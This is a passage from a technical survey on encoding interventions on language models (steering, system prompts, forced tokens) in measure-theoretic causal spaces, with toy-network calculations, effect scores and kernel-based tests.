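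The third intervention in the table has the same result as setting the prompt to 1 and leaving H alone. In both cases H is 1, and it becomes −1 if someone later changes the prompt to 0. All eight kernels of the resulting causal spaces agree. But by the appendix's criterion, the intervention is hard if U = {X} and not hard if U = {X, H}, so the label depends on how the modeller describes the intervention.

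By the appendix's criterion, every intervention on H alone is hard, because L is always trivial when U has only one coordinate. Park and colleagues also prove more generally that after an intervention on U, coordinates outside U have no causal effect on events inside it, so an encoding of steering must include the prompt in U. The footnote's claim that Q and L can give any soft intervention is true only if U can be enlarged in this way.

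According to another result in the appendix, a hard intervention cannot give coordinates a causal effect on an event if they had none before. A non-trivial L can create such an effect when U includes the coordinates on both sides of the new link, so it can produce the new dependences that Massidda and colleagues exclude from soft interventions.

### Applying the replacement after the kernel

In *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2025) use causal spaces with a different rule for interventions. They study problems in which the label causes the data, as when a disease causes what doctors see on an X-ray. They aim to learn features that remain useful in a new environment, such as another hospital.

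They define an intervention as a map Q(A | ω), which gives the probability of event A and may depend on the outcome ω. The intervention is hard if Q does not vary with ω and soft if it may. The new kernels are

K_S^do(ω, A) = ∫ K_S(ω, dω′) Q(A | ω′).

Here the old kernel produces a complete outcome, and Q then changes it. The 2023 rule uses the reverse order.

The difference matters as soon as something depends on the changed coordinate. To steer the toy network with this rule, let S be empty, so that K_S is the observational measure P. Let Q add 2 to the activation and leave the rest of the outcome alone. The calculation then has three steps:

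1. P produces a complete run. With probability 0.9 the prompt and the activation are both 1, and with probability 0.1 they are 0 and −1. The output is already part of the run.
2. Q changes the activation from 1 to 3, or from −1 to 1.
3. The output keeps its old value, so Y = 1 still has probability 0.685.

Adding 2 during the run and then computing the output gives 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.731 ≈ 0.930. Applying the rule with this Q has the same effect as changing the logged activation after the run and leaving the logged output unchanged.

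Hard interventions have a similar problem. If Q does not depend on ω′, the integral reduces to Q(A), as Behnam and Wang show in their proof, and the result no longer depends on the causal kernel. To find out how the output responds when H is 0, one would have to specify that response in Q beforehand.

The resulting kernels can also violate the second axiom of causal spaces, which requires coordinates to take the values assigned to them. Suppose someone sets H to 0 after the intervention that adds 2. The old kernel gives H = 0, then Q adds 2, so the activation ends up at 2. Under the 2023 rule, setting H to 0 overrides the earlier change.

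The rule does give the right answer when nothing else in the model depends on the changed coordinate. Editing an X-ray image, for example, doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. It can even handle steering if Q itself recomputes everything downstream, that is, if

Q(A | ω′) = K_XH((x′, h′ + 2), A).

This choice reruns the rest of the network on the prompt and the shifted activation from the finished run, which gives 0.930. But the effect on the output then comes from a causal kernel that the user has built into Q. The 2023 order is better for trained models because it passes the changed activation through the later layers without this extra work.

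The appendix proofs that the new kernel exists and has the required properties contain no step that restores the effect on later variables. In another proof, Behnam and Wang write that intervening on the label breaks the link from label to image, so that the label no longer affects the image. This contradicts the usual meaning of an intervention, which cuts only the arrows into the variable being intervened on.

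A worked example later in the same appendix restores the effect. Its label Y, environment E and observed feature X are each either 0 or 1. When Y = 0, the feature is 1 with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. When Y = 1, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. Behnam and Wang obtain 0.6 and 0.8 for the intervention do(Y = 1), so the label affects the feature. They get this result by putting Q before the kernel, and they do not comment on the change of order.

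The same example introduces yet another definition of a soft intervention, as a mixture of the original kernel and the one after a hard intervention:

(1 − α) K_S + α K_S^do,

where α is the strength of the intervention. With α = 0.5, for instance, a case with Y = 0 in the first environment has probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. This amounts to making the hard intervention in half the cases and leaving the others alone. The mixture includes downstream effects, but it cannot represent steering. For any α below 1, some runs keep their old activation, whereas steering shifts the activation in every run. At α = 1, the intervention is hard and the activation no longer depends on the prompt.

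The experiments also use mixtures. One uses coloured images of handwritten digits, and even digits are red with probability 0.75 in one environment. The hard intervention raises this to 1, and the soft one, with α = 0.5, raises it to 0.875. Accuracy was 99.2% with the hard intervention and 99.4% with the soft one, and Behnam and Wang cite such results to support their claim that the framework handles both kinds. However, they created the soft interventions by mixing colour probabilities when they generated the data, so we can't tell from the accuracies whether Q should come before or after the kernel.

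*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026), by the same two researchers, extends the framework to problems where the learner does not know the causal structure in advance. It describes do(X = x) in the standard way, as cutting the arrows into X, but its learning method avoids explicit calculations with the do-operator.

### Hard in one set of coordinates, soft in another

Even under a single definition, the same physical change can be hard in one description of a system and soft in another. In an example from Massidda and colleagues, a detailed description has integers X₁ and X₂ and their product X₃, while a coarse one records only whether each integer is even. Doubling X₂ is a soft intervention in the detailed description because the result still depends on the original number. In the coarse description it is a hard intervention, because the doubled number is always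 even and the second variable is therefore set to "even" whatever its original value.

The coarse description remains accurate here because the parity of a product depends only on the parities of its factors, but some simplifications are not accurate. In the toy network, steering adds 2 to H, which makes the activation positive for both prompts. If we record only the sign of H, this looks like a hard intervention that sets the sign to "positive". That description predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.731, as in ordinary runs with a positive activation. The steered network gives 0.930, because the output depends on more than the sign of H.

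Coarse descriptions can also make a soft intervention ambiguous. In another example from Massidda and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ are never both odd, and the intervention replaces their product with their sum. If the coarse description records only parity, two rules fit the intervention. One says the sum is even exactly when the numbers have the same parity, and the other says it is even exactly when both numbers are even. These rules disagree only when both numbers are odd, so the values that occur can't show which is right. To remove the ambiguity, Massidda and colleagues require the coarse description to agree with the detailed one for every combination of values, including those that never occur. This requirement is relevant to trained models because steering can produce activations that no prompt would.

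Whether an intervention is soft can depend on the choice of coordinates, even when changing coordinates loses no information. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1 for one prompt, and 5 and 1 for another. Someone sets their sum to 0 and keeps their difference. The activations become 1 and −1 for the first prompt, and 2 and −2 for the second. Each neuron's activation still depends on the prompt, so the intervention is soft if the coordinates are the neurons, but it is a hard intervention on the sum if the coordinates are the sum and the difference. Geiger and colleagues prove more generally that one can essentially treat the interventionals in an intervention algebra as hard interventions on a translated set of variables.

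Steering the toy network becomes a hard intervention in the same way. Let D = H − (2X − 1) be the difference between the activation and its usual value for the prompt, so D is normally 0. In the coordinates X, D and Y, the output is 1 with probability sigmoid(2X − 1 + D). Adding 2 to the activation means setting D to 2, which is a hard intervention on D and gives the correct probability of 0.930. But setting the activation to 0, which was a hard intervention on H, now requires D := 1 − 2X. This is a soft intervention because the value of D depends on the prompt.

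## Causal effects on events: the questions a causal space can answer

Once someone has encoded an intervention, the kernels of a causal space give the probability of any event under that intervention. Park and Zhou use these probabilities to define when an intervention has an effect and how large the effect is.

Definitions of causal effects usually concern variables, such as the dose of a drug and a patient's blood pressure. In an image or a text, the variables are pixels or tokens. A single pixel or token seldom means much, so people ask instead whether an image contains a cat or whether a text is about politics. Each of these properties is an event, meaning a set of images or texts. Causes can be just as specific. For example, the useful question is which prompts affect whether a language model writes about sport, since it is trivially true that the prompt has some effect.

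This section uses the same toy network as the previous two, with H = 2X − 1 and P(Y = 1) = 0.685. The figures below for this network are calculations, not results from the literature.

### Active, absent and dormant effects

Setting the coordinates in U to their values in an outcome ω has an active effect on an event A if

K_U(ω, A) ≠ P(A).

Setting the activation to 3 has an active effect on Y = 1, because K_H(3, Y = 1) = 0.953 and P(Y = 1) = 0.685.

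Having no effect at all is a much stronger condition than having no active effect. It requires

K_S((ω_{S∩U}, ω′_{S∖U}), A) = K_{S∖U}(ω′_{S∖U}, A)

for every set S of coordinates and every choice of ω′. In other words, whatever else anyone sets, giving coordinates in U their values from ω as well makes no difference to A. An effect is dormant if it is not active but this stronger condition fails, so that the intervention matters only in combination with another one.

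| Intervention | Event | Probability before | Probability after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set H to 3 | Y = 1 | 0.685 | 0.953 | Active |
| Set H to 0.776 | Y = 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 | Dormant |
| Set H to 3 | X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |

Setting H to 0.776 has no active effect on the event Y = 1 because the sigmoid of 0.776 is 0.685, which is also P(Y = 1) without any intervention. If the prompt has already been set to 0, however, the output is 1 with probability 0.269, and also setting H to 0.776 raises this to 0.685. The value of H without an active effect depends on the mix of prompts. If only half the prompts were 1, P(Y = 1) would be 0.5 and that value would be 0.

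Park and colleagues defined the three kinds of effect in 2023, but for whole coordinates rather than single values. By their definition, H has an active effect on Y = 1 because at least one of its values does. A whole coordinate can still have a dormant effect. Suppose two components C and D are independent fair coins, and the output is 1 exactly when they differ. Setting either one alone leaves the probability of a 1 at one half, but setting both determines the output. A researcher who tests a model's components one at a time would miss this pair. Backup components, which take over when a researcher removes another component, are a likely source of dormant effects in language models. Showing that each component has no effect at all, not just no active effect, is safer because Park and colleagues prove that if two sets of coordinates each have no effect at all on an event, their union has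 none either.

An active effect can come from breaking a link rather than from the value someone sets. Suppose the prompt is a fair coin, H copies it, and the output is 1 only when H and the prompt differ. In ordinary runs the output is never 1. Setting H to 0 makes it 1 half the time, and so does setting H to 1. Both values have an active effect, but you can't tell from the output which one the researcher chose. Under a standard definition for structural causal models, which Park and Zhou cite, H has an effect only if the output depends on H when H is drawn at random, so H has no effect here. Park and Zhou prove that if no value of U has an active effect on A, then A is independent of the coordinates in U under any replacement measure Q, which means U has no effect on A under the standard definition either.

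### Conditional effects

The same intervention can matter in some cases and not in others. An intervention has an active effect on A conditional on an event G if

P^do(U,ω)(A | G) ≠ P(A | G),

where P^do(U,ω) is another way of writing K_U(ω, ·). Both measures must give G a positive probability, since otherwise one of the conditional probabilities does not exist. Setting the toy network's activation to 1 has no effect on Y = 1 conditional on X = 1, because the activation is 1 for that prompt anyway. Conditional on X = 0, it raises the probability from 0.269 to 0.731.

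In Park and Zhou's running example, a traveller can buy insurance for 30 Swiss francs or pay 1,000 francs if there is an accident. Making the traveller buy insurance lowers the probability of paying 1,000 francs from 0.00625 to 0. Conditional on a trip without danger, the intervention has no effect, because the probability was already 0. Conditional on a highly dangerous trip, it again lowers the probability from 0.00625 to 0.

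However, insured travellers also take more risks, and the share of highly dangerous trips rises from 20% to 30%, so the conditional comparison is between two different groups of trips. The definition allows this, and it can produce effects that nobody would call causal. In ordinary runs of the toy network with Y = 1, the prompt is 1 with probability 0.961. After someone sets H to 3, the same conditional probability is 0.9, because the output no longer carries information about the prompt. Setting H therefore has an active effect on the prompt conditional on Y = 1, although it has no effect on the prompt itself. Conditional effects are easier to interpret when G concerns something that the intervention cannot change, such as the prompt when someone sets an activation.

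Park and Zhou also define effects conditional on a whole sigma-algebra, such as all the events about H. They then compare the two conditional probabilities of A at almost every value of H. This comparison makes sense only if the two measures give probability zero to the same events about H, a condition called mutual absolute continuity. Clamping H at 3 violates it, because the clamp raises the probability of H = 3 from 0 to 1 and lowers that of H = 1 from 0.9 to 0. Effects of this clamp conditional on H are therefore undefined, but effects conditional on X are defined because the clamp doesn't change the distribution of prompts.

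Clamping H at 1, a value that does occur, fails in the same way, because the probability of H = −1 drops from 0.1 to 0. We can still condition on the single event H = 1, which has positive probability under both measures. But if a real activation has a continuous distribution, every exact value has probability zero in ordinary runs, so a researcher would have to condition on a range of values instead. For example, conditional on H > 0, clamping the toy network's activation at 3 raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0.731 to 0.953.

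### Effects after another intervention

Instead of selecting the runs where H has some value, one can set H first and then ask whether the prompt still matters. Setting U to its values in ω has no active effect on A after an intervention on V if

K_{U∪V}((ω_U, ω′_{V∖U}), A) = K_V((ω_{U∩V}, ω′_{V∖U}), A)

for every choice of ω′. Park and colleagues called a version of this a conditional effect in 2023, while Park and Zhou keep that name for conditioning in the usual sense.

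In the toy network, K_XH((x, h), Y = 1) and K_H(h, Y = 1) both equal sigmoid(h), so the prompt has no active effect on the output after an intervention on H. All of its influence passes through the activation. In the earlier toy network, the probability of Y = 1 was 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3H and half the prompts were 1. Setting H to 1 there makes the probability 0.5, and setting the prompt to 0 as well lowers it to 0.4, so some of the prompt's influence bypasses H. Such comparisons can test whether a particular activation carries all of the prompt's influence on the output.

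Park and Zhou prove that if U and V have no coordinates in common, the absence of an effect carries over to any replacement measure Q on V. For instance, the prompt has no active effect after H is randomly overwritten, whatever distribution the new values come from. The result does not cover steering, because steering is encoded with both X and H in V, and a later change of prompt acts on X again. If the internal mechanism L keeps the link from prompt to activation, setting the prompt to 0 after steering by 2 lowers the probability of Y = 1 from 0.930 to 0.731. Under Park and Zhou's rule, which leaves out L, the probability would stay at 0.930, and the prompt would seem to have no effect on a steered network.

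### Scoring the size of an effect

In a large network, almost any change to an activation will shift almost every output probability a little, so knowing that an effect is active says little. Park and Zhou's mean effect score measures its size:

score = f(P^do(U,Q)(A)) − f(P(A)).

The scale function f determines how much a change counts at different starting probabilities. It must never decrease, must be symmetric around one half, and must satisfy f(0) = −½, f(½) = 0 and f(1) = ½. The simplest choice is f₁(x) = x − ½, which makes the score the difference between the two probabilities. Setting H to 3 then scores 0.953 − 0.685 = 0.268. The score allows any Q, so it also covers soft interventions. Steering by 2, for example, scores 0.246.

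A plain difference treats a rise from 0 to 0.05 like a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. Someone worried about rare but harmful outputs might want the first to count for more. Park and Zhou offer

f₂(x) = sinh(x − ½) / (2 sinh ½),

which is steeper near 0 and 1, but only slightly. It scores the two rises at 0.053 and 0.048, and setting H to 3 at 0.271. They acknowledge that the difference is mild and that one could choose a function with more emphasis on the extremes. One that meets their conditions, though they do not mention it, is arcsin(2x − 1)/π, which scores the same two rises at 0.144 and 0.032. The ranking of two interventions can therefore depend on f, and a study that reports scores should say which function it used.

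Effects can also cancel in the mean score. For example, redrawing H from its usual distribution scores 0, even though setting H to 1 raises the probability of Y = 1 by 0.046 and setting it to −1 lowers it by 0.416. The maximum effect score instead uses the largest change over a set B of possible values for U. It is the difference f(K_U(ω, A)) − f(P(A)), with its sign, at the value in B where the two terms are furthest apart. For B = {−1, 1} and the scale f₁, the score is −0.416.

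There may be no largest change. If B contains all real numbers, lower and lower activations push the probability of Y = 1 towards 0 without reaching it, so no value of H gives the largest change. Restricting B to the interval from −3 to 3 gives a largest change, with a score of −0.637 at H = −3. The score therefore depends on the interval the researcher chooses.

### From one event to a whole distribution

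Whether an intervention changes the output in any way is a question about many events at once. To answer it, Park and Zhou replace the difference between two numbers with a measure D of the difference between two distributions, and define the mean effect score as D(P^do(U,Q), P). The maximum score extends in the same way. D need not be a single number, and different choices of D measure different changes. Making the traveller buy insurance raises the average payment by 8.45 francs but lowers its variance by about 6,245, because the traveller no longer risks paying 1,000 francs.

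One choice they mention is the kernel mean embedding, which uses a reproducing kernel k, the similarity function that is unrelated to Markov kernels. The embedding of a distribution P is the function

μ_P(t) = ∫ k(x, t) P(dx),

which gives the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. The kernel determines how much of the distribution survives. As *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains, the linear kernel, which multiplies two numbers together, keeps only the mean, while the kernel (xx′ + 1)² keeps the mean and the second moment, and so the variance. Characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, lose nothing: two distributions have the same embedding only if they are identical.

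The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give its standard formula, which in squared form is

MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b),

where a and a′ are independent draws from one distribution and b and b′ from the other. If the distributions differ, draws from the same one tend to be more alike than draws from different ones, and the result is positive. For the toy network's output, let k be 1 if two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Then MMD² is twice the squared difference in probability. Setting H to 3 gives 2 × 0.268² ≈ 0.143, and an MMD of about 0.379.

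For longer outputs, suppose a model writes "taxes should fall" and "taxes should rise" in two ordinary runs, and "taxes must fall" and "wages must rise" in two runs with an intervention. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same word:

| | taxes should fall | taxes should rise | taxes must fall | wages must rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxes should fall | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
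| taxes should rise | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| taxes must fall | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| wages must rise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Liu and Gandy's estimate averages each block of the table. Comparisons within the ordinary pair average 2.5, those within the intervened pair average 2, and those between the two pairs average 1, so the estimate of MMD² is 2.5 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.5. This estimate is too high on average because it compares each text with itself. Without those comparisons, it is 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1. With so few samples, neither number is evidence of a real difference.

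Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this kernel to check whether companies that offer access to a language model run the original version. They call the squared distance the MMD, so their values are not directly comparable with those of other papers. They also considered the kernel that is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise. It can detect any difference with enough samples, but long outputs rarely repeat. In the example above, all four texts are different, so the estimate without self-comparisons is exactly 0.

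The Hamming kernel needs fewer samples but misses some differences, so the choice of kernel determines which effects a researcher can find. For example, if one model writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, each position has the same mix of words in both models, and the MMD is 0.

### Choosing a control

All of these definitions compare an intervention with the observational measure P, whereas medical trials usually compare a treatment with a chosen control, such as a placebo. The choice of comparison matters for trained models too, because P depends on the mix of prompts, which may reflect who uses the model more than how the model behaves.

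Park and Zhou recover the usual comparison by intervening twice. The first intervention applies the control and creates a new causal space with its own observational measure. The second applies the treatment, which overwrites the control. If D is the difference in means, the result is the average treatment effect, the standard measure in statistics. In the toy network, with H = 0 as the control, the effect of setting H to 3 on the probability of Y = 1 is 0.953 − 0.5 = 0.453, compared with 0.268 when the baseline is P.

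An earlier definition starts with a control and also takes account of differences between cases. Park, Shalit and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effect with Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings and U-Statistic Regression*, define this effect as

D(P(Y₀ | X = x), P(Y₁ | X = x)),

where Y₀ is the outcome under the control, Y₁ the outcome under the treatment, and X a description of the case. With the MMD as D, it detects changes of any kind in the distribution of outcomes. For the toy network, let the control be to leave H alone and the treatment be to set it to 3. With the kernel that is 1 for equal outputs, the effect is 0.313 for the prompt 1 and 0.967 for the prompt 0.

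The MMD gives the size of a difference but not its direction. To show the direction, Park, Shalit and colleagues plot the witness function, the treated embedding minus the control embedding. It is positive where treated outcomes are more common and negative where control outcomes are. They applied it to data from an American job-training programme, looking at young, unmarried Black participants without work in the two preceding years. Training shifted earnings towards higher values among those with a high-school diploma and had a much weaker effect among those without one.

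Their method estimates the effect by regression across cases, since each participant either received training or did not. It requires overlap, meaning that both treatment and control must be possible for every kind of case. It also becomes unreliable when X has many dimensions, as a prompt does. Someone who can run a model avoids most of this difficulty by running the same prompt hundreds of times with the intervention and hundreds of times without it.

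### Leaving coordinates out

Any practical description of a trained model omits most of its activations. Park and Zhou define the corresponding operation on causal spaces, marginalisation, which drops some coordinates and keeps the kernels for the rest, restricted to events that involve only the remaining coordinates.

Marginalisation preserves active effects, because they involve only K_U and P, and neither changes for the events that remain. It can, however, remove dormant effects. In the full toy network, setting H to 0.776 has a dormant effect on Y = 1, which appears only when we also set the prompt. If we drop the prompt and keep only H and Y, the model no longer allows that second intervention, so the same setting of H has no effect. Similarly, if we drop the coin D, the coin C seems irrelevant to the output.

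Finding no effect in a simplified model therefore doesn't establish that there is none in the full model, although no effect in the full model does imply none in the simplified one. Experiments can rarely check the full model, because the definition covers every set of other coordinates and all their values. The order of computation can sometimes settle the question. For example, within a single pass through the network, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, regardless of which other coordinates are set or to what values.

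### What sampling can supply

Park and Zhou define effects for exact probabilities and leave estimation, statistical tests and identification to others. Identification means working out the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* (Chen and Darwiche, 2026) shows that identification can be possible for particular values of the variables even when it is impossible for the variables as a whole, given extra knowledge such as independences that hold only in certain contexts. A researcher with access to a model's activations can usually skip identification by making the intervention and sampling outputs.

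The number of samples needed depends on the size of the effect. Setting the toy network's prompt to 1 changes the probability of Y = 1 by only 0.046. With 100 runs for each condition, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.064, which is larger than the effect. With 1,000 runs it is about 0.020. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and the same is true of the error in an estimated kernel mean embedding.

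*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a test for whole texts that works with any change to a prompt or model. The test samples outputs with and without the change and measures how similar they are in meaning, both within the unchanged group and between the two groups. It then shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the observed one. The original prompt or model serves as the chosen control. Gao and colleagues' test uses the MMD and compares outputs only when they come from the same prompt, so it can detect changes that cancel out across prompts. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, its median power was 77.4%, so it typically detected a changed model about three times in four.

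Neither test can establish that an intervention has no active effect. For example, Park, Shalit and colleagues simulated a treatment that raised every outcome by 4 on average. Their test detected the effect when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1 but not when it was 20, although the two distributions still differed by construction.

Liu and Gandy address this problem with a test that assumes the MMD is at least some margin θ and rejects this assumption only if the samples are similar enough. A rejection is evidence that any effect is smaller than θ, though not that it is zero. When samples are small, versions of the test that rely on a normal approximation can produce too many false findings of equivalence, while a version based on resampling controls this error. The researcher still has to decide how small an effect is negligible and express that as an MMD, whose scale depends on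 the kernel.

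## Prompting and forced output tokens

Of the four ways to change a trained model, prompting is the easiest to encode in a causal space, because a prompt is an input and nothing inside the model causes it. In an appendix, Park and Zhou work through an example that treats the prompt as one block of text. This is enough to study the effect of a whole prompt, but system prompts and forced output tokens require dividing the text into smaller parts.

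### From prompts to texts

The example starts from a finite vocabulary of tokens, including one that marks the end of a text. Prompts and outputs are sequences of these tokens, each in its own product space, and the model's weights stay fixed. One kernel, K_X, takes a prompt x and returns a distribution over outputs. If μ is the distribution of the prompts that users send, an event A about the output has probability

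P(A) = ∫ μ(dx) K_X(x, A).

Park and Zhou also assume that generation ends with probability 1 for every prompt, a property called tightness. This holds if the chance of stopping never falls below some fixed positive number, but a positive chance at every step is not enough. Suppose a model ends its text at step t with probability 1/(t + 1)², so 1/4 at the first step and 1/9 at the second. These chances shrink so fast that the model never stops with probability 1/2. Under tightness, an event such as "the text is about politics" only needs to be defined for finite texts.

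A causal space with a prompt and an output needs four kernels, and the example gives only P and K_X. The order of computation determines the other two. Forcing the output leaves the prompts distributed as μ, and setting both the prompt and the output makes the outcome deterministic. These two kernels, and the encodings of system prompts and forced tokens below, follow from the definitions and are not taken from the literature.

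### A progressive prompt and conservative text

Park and Zhou consider texts about politics, some in a progressive tone, some in a conservative tone and some in neither. Political texts are a tiny share of what users ask for, so each kind has very low probability under P. Setting the prompt to a request for a politically progressive text makes progressive text far more likely. It also makes conservative text less likely, but that probability was already close to 0, so the effect is negligible.

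The result changes if we look only at political prompts. Suppose that 2% of prompts ask for political text and only these prompts produce it. Of those texts, 10% are progressive and 10% are conservative.

| Probability of | All prompts | Political prompts only | After setting the progressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive text | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| Conservative text | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

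The progressive prompt lowers the probability of conservative text by 0.001 overall, but by 0.099 conditional on a political prompt. Both comparisons use the last column because every run after the intervention has a political prompt. The conditional effect therefore compares the progressive prompt with the average political prompt. For a non-political prompt, such as a request for a recipe, the conditional effect is undefined because no run after the intervention has a political prompt.

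The example assumes that the model follows the prompt, which is not always true. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell models to take a left-wing or right-wing position, then asked them 200 yes-or-no political questions. Most models changed few answers between the two positions, although GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano changed many.

### A system prompt in front of the user's text

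A system prompt is an instruction that a company places before the user's text. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes several layers of system prompts. The model's developer writes one, a business that builds on the model adds another, and each party sees only its own. Park and Zhou mention a similar change, adding "Answer in a politically neutral tone" to a prompt, which matters a lot if the earlier text is about politics and hardly at all otherwise.

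To model adding a 20-token instruction before the user's text, the causal space needs one coordinate for the user's request, R, and another for the full prompt, X. We can't model this change by setting X to a fixed value, because X still depends on R. Giving each token position its own coordinate doesn't work either, because setting the first 20 positions to the instruction would overwrite the user's first 20 tokens instead of shifting them to later positions.

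In the toy network, let R be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Let X be the pair (i, R), where i is 1 if there is a system prompt and 0 if there is none. The activation is H = 2(R + i) − 1, so the network behaves as before when i is 0. Adding the system prompt replaces X := (0, R) with X := (1, R). Under the 2023 rule for interventions:

- U is {R, X}.
- Q draws R from its usual distribution and puts X at (1, R).
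- L keeps the link from request to full prompt, so that setting R to r puts X at (1, r).

This system prompt raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.685 to 0.930. With the prompt in place, that probability is 0.731 if someone sets the request to 0 and 0.953 if they set it to 1. Adding 2 to the activation gave the same figures, because the prompt raises H by 2 for every request.

Now suppose the causal space contains the full prompt but not the request. Q can still give X its new distribution, and the output is still 1 with probability 0.930. But the researcher can no longer specify "change the request and keep the system prompt". Setting X to (0, 0), the bare request, removes the system prompt and gives 0.269. Setting X to (1, 0) gives the correct 0.731, but only because the researcher has restored the system prompt by hand. The researcher also can't use the merged version to distinguish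 a company that adds an instruction from a population of users who all type it themselves.

One can sometimes still condition on the request after it is merged with the system prompt into a single variable X. If the full prompt shows where the user's text begins, "the request is 0" is still an event about X, and one can compare runs in which it holds with and without the system prompt. If the company's software shortens or rewrites the request before merging it, conditioning on the request may be impossible too.

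Another option is to give the instruction its own coordinate beside R. Adding a system prompt is then a hard intervention on that coordinate, as long as every user gets the same instruction. If software chooses the instruction after reading the request, the intervention is soft again.

The position of a text may matter as well as its content. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They then asked for descriptions of all 50 groups and measured how far the negative sentiment in each description varied with the user's identity. This range was wider when the identity was in the system prompt for five of the six models, by as much as 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity, which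 could account for some of the difference.

### What prompt experiments estimate

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied only the system prompt. They wrote eight families of system prompts at three levels of detail. One family told the model to answer directly where possible, and another told it to refuse requests that could enable harm. They tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests from published benchmarks. The ten open-weight models received 850 requests under each system prompt, while the three frontier models received 28 to 30 because of the cost.

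From the refusal rates on the two kinds of request, they computed

d′ = z(p_unsafe) − z(p_safe) and c = −½ (z(p_unsafe) + z(p_safe)),

where z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model is readier to refuse requests of both kinds.

System prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.302 for the refusing family and 0.553 for the answering family, and was lower for the refusing family in all 13 models. Family averages for d′ differed much less, with 2.46 for the answering family and 2.25 for one that told models to rely on evidence. At a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% for safe ones. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 without significantly changing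 d′.

In a causal space, these are effects of the system prompt on refusal, conditional on whether the request is safe. The control is another system prompt rather than P, and the averages apply to benchmark requests, not to what people usually ask. A language model sorted the responses into refusals and five other types, but its labels are imperfect, and a human rater agreed with 72 of the 105 labels checked.

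Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, measured the side effects of a prompt change. They switched one trait in a prompt's description of the user, such as a taste for risk, and kept the question fixed. The question concerned an unrelated choice, such as a bright or a muted phone case. They measured the change in the model's choices by total variation distance, which for two options is the absolute change in the probability of either one. They tested five open-weight models in 477 invented settings. Even when the prompt stated that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, the distance exceeded 0.15 in 37.7% to 76.3% of settings, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced that share to at most 3.6%. Each comparison estimates the effect of one exact prompt relative to another.

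Researchers usually want to know about a property of the prompt, though, rather than one exact wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1%. They argue that every edit combines the property of interest with incidental changes of wording, so experimenters should compare the edit's effect with that of a paraphrase of similar length. When they made this comparison for an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to gender and style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

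In a causal space, K_X gives the effect of an exact text. Finding the effect of "the patient is a woman" also requires choosing a replacement measure Q over the many texts that describe a female patient, and different choices of Q can give different answers. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe their tests as estimates of an average effect over the particular wordings they used.

### Forcing the first words of an answer

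A developer can also write the first words of an answer and let the model continue. This is an intervention on output coordinates, with one coordinate for each token. It resembles conditioning on those words but is not equivalent to it. In the original toy network, where the prompt X is 0 or 1, observing an output changes the probability of each prompt, while forcing that output does not.

The difference carries over to later tokens. Suppose the network produces a second token Y₂, which is 1 with probability sigmoid(H + Y).

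| | Probability that X = 1 | Probability that Y₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observe Y = 1 | 0.961 | 0.866 |
| Force Y = 1 | 0.900 | 0.843 |
| Observe Y = 0 | 0.768 | 0.624 |
| Force Y = 0 | 0.900 | 0.685 |

Let k(x, y) be the probability that Y₂ = 1 when the prompt is x and the first token is y. The last column comes from two sums:

observing: Σₓ P(X = x | Y = y) k(x, y)

forcing: Σₓ P(X = x) k(x, y)

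The network computes k(x, y) from the text alone, so the result is the same whether the sampler produced the first token or a developer typed it. The sums for observing and forcing the token differ only in the weight they give each prompt. With a single fixed prompt, that weight is 1 in both sums, so observing and forcing give the same probability. For example, with the prompt X = 1 and a first token of 1, the probability that Y₂ = 1 is 0.881 in both cases.

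The agreement between conditioning and intervening depends on fixing the whole prompt. If an outside tester fixes the user's message while the company varies a hidden system prompt, the two can differ. The tester also has to fix any output before the forced token. Forcing the tenth token while the first nine vary is different from selecting runs where the model happened to produce that token in the tenth position, because the first nine tokens influence both the tenth and the eleventh. A developer can also force any token, whereas conditioning requires one that the sampler could have produced.

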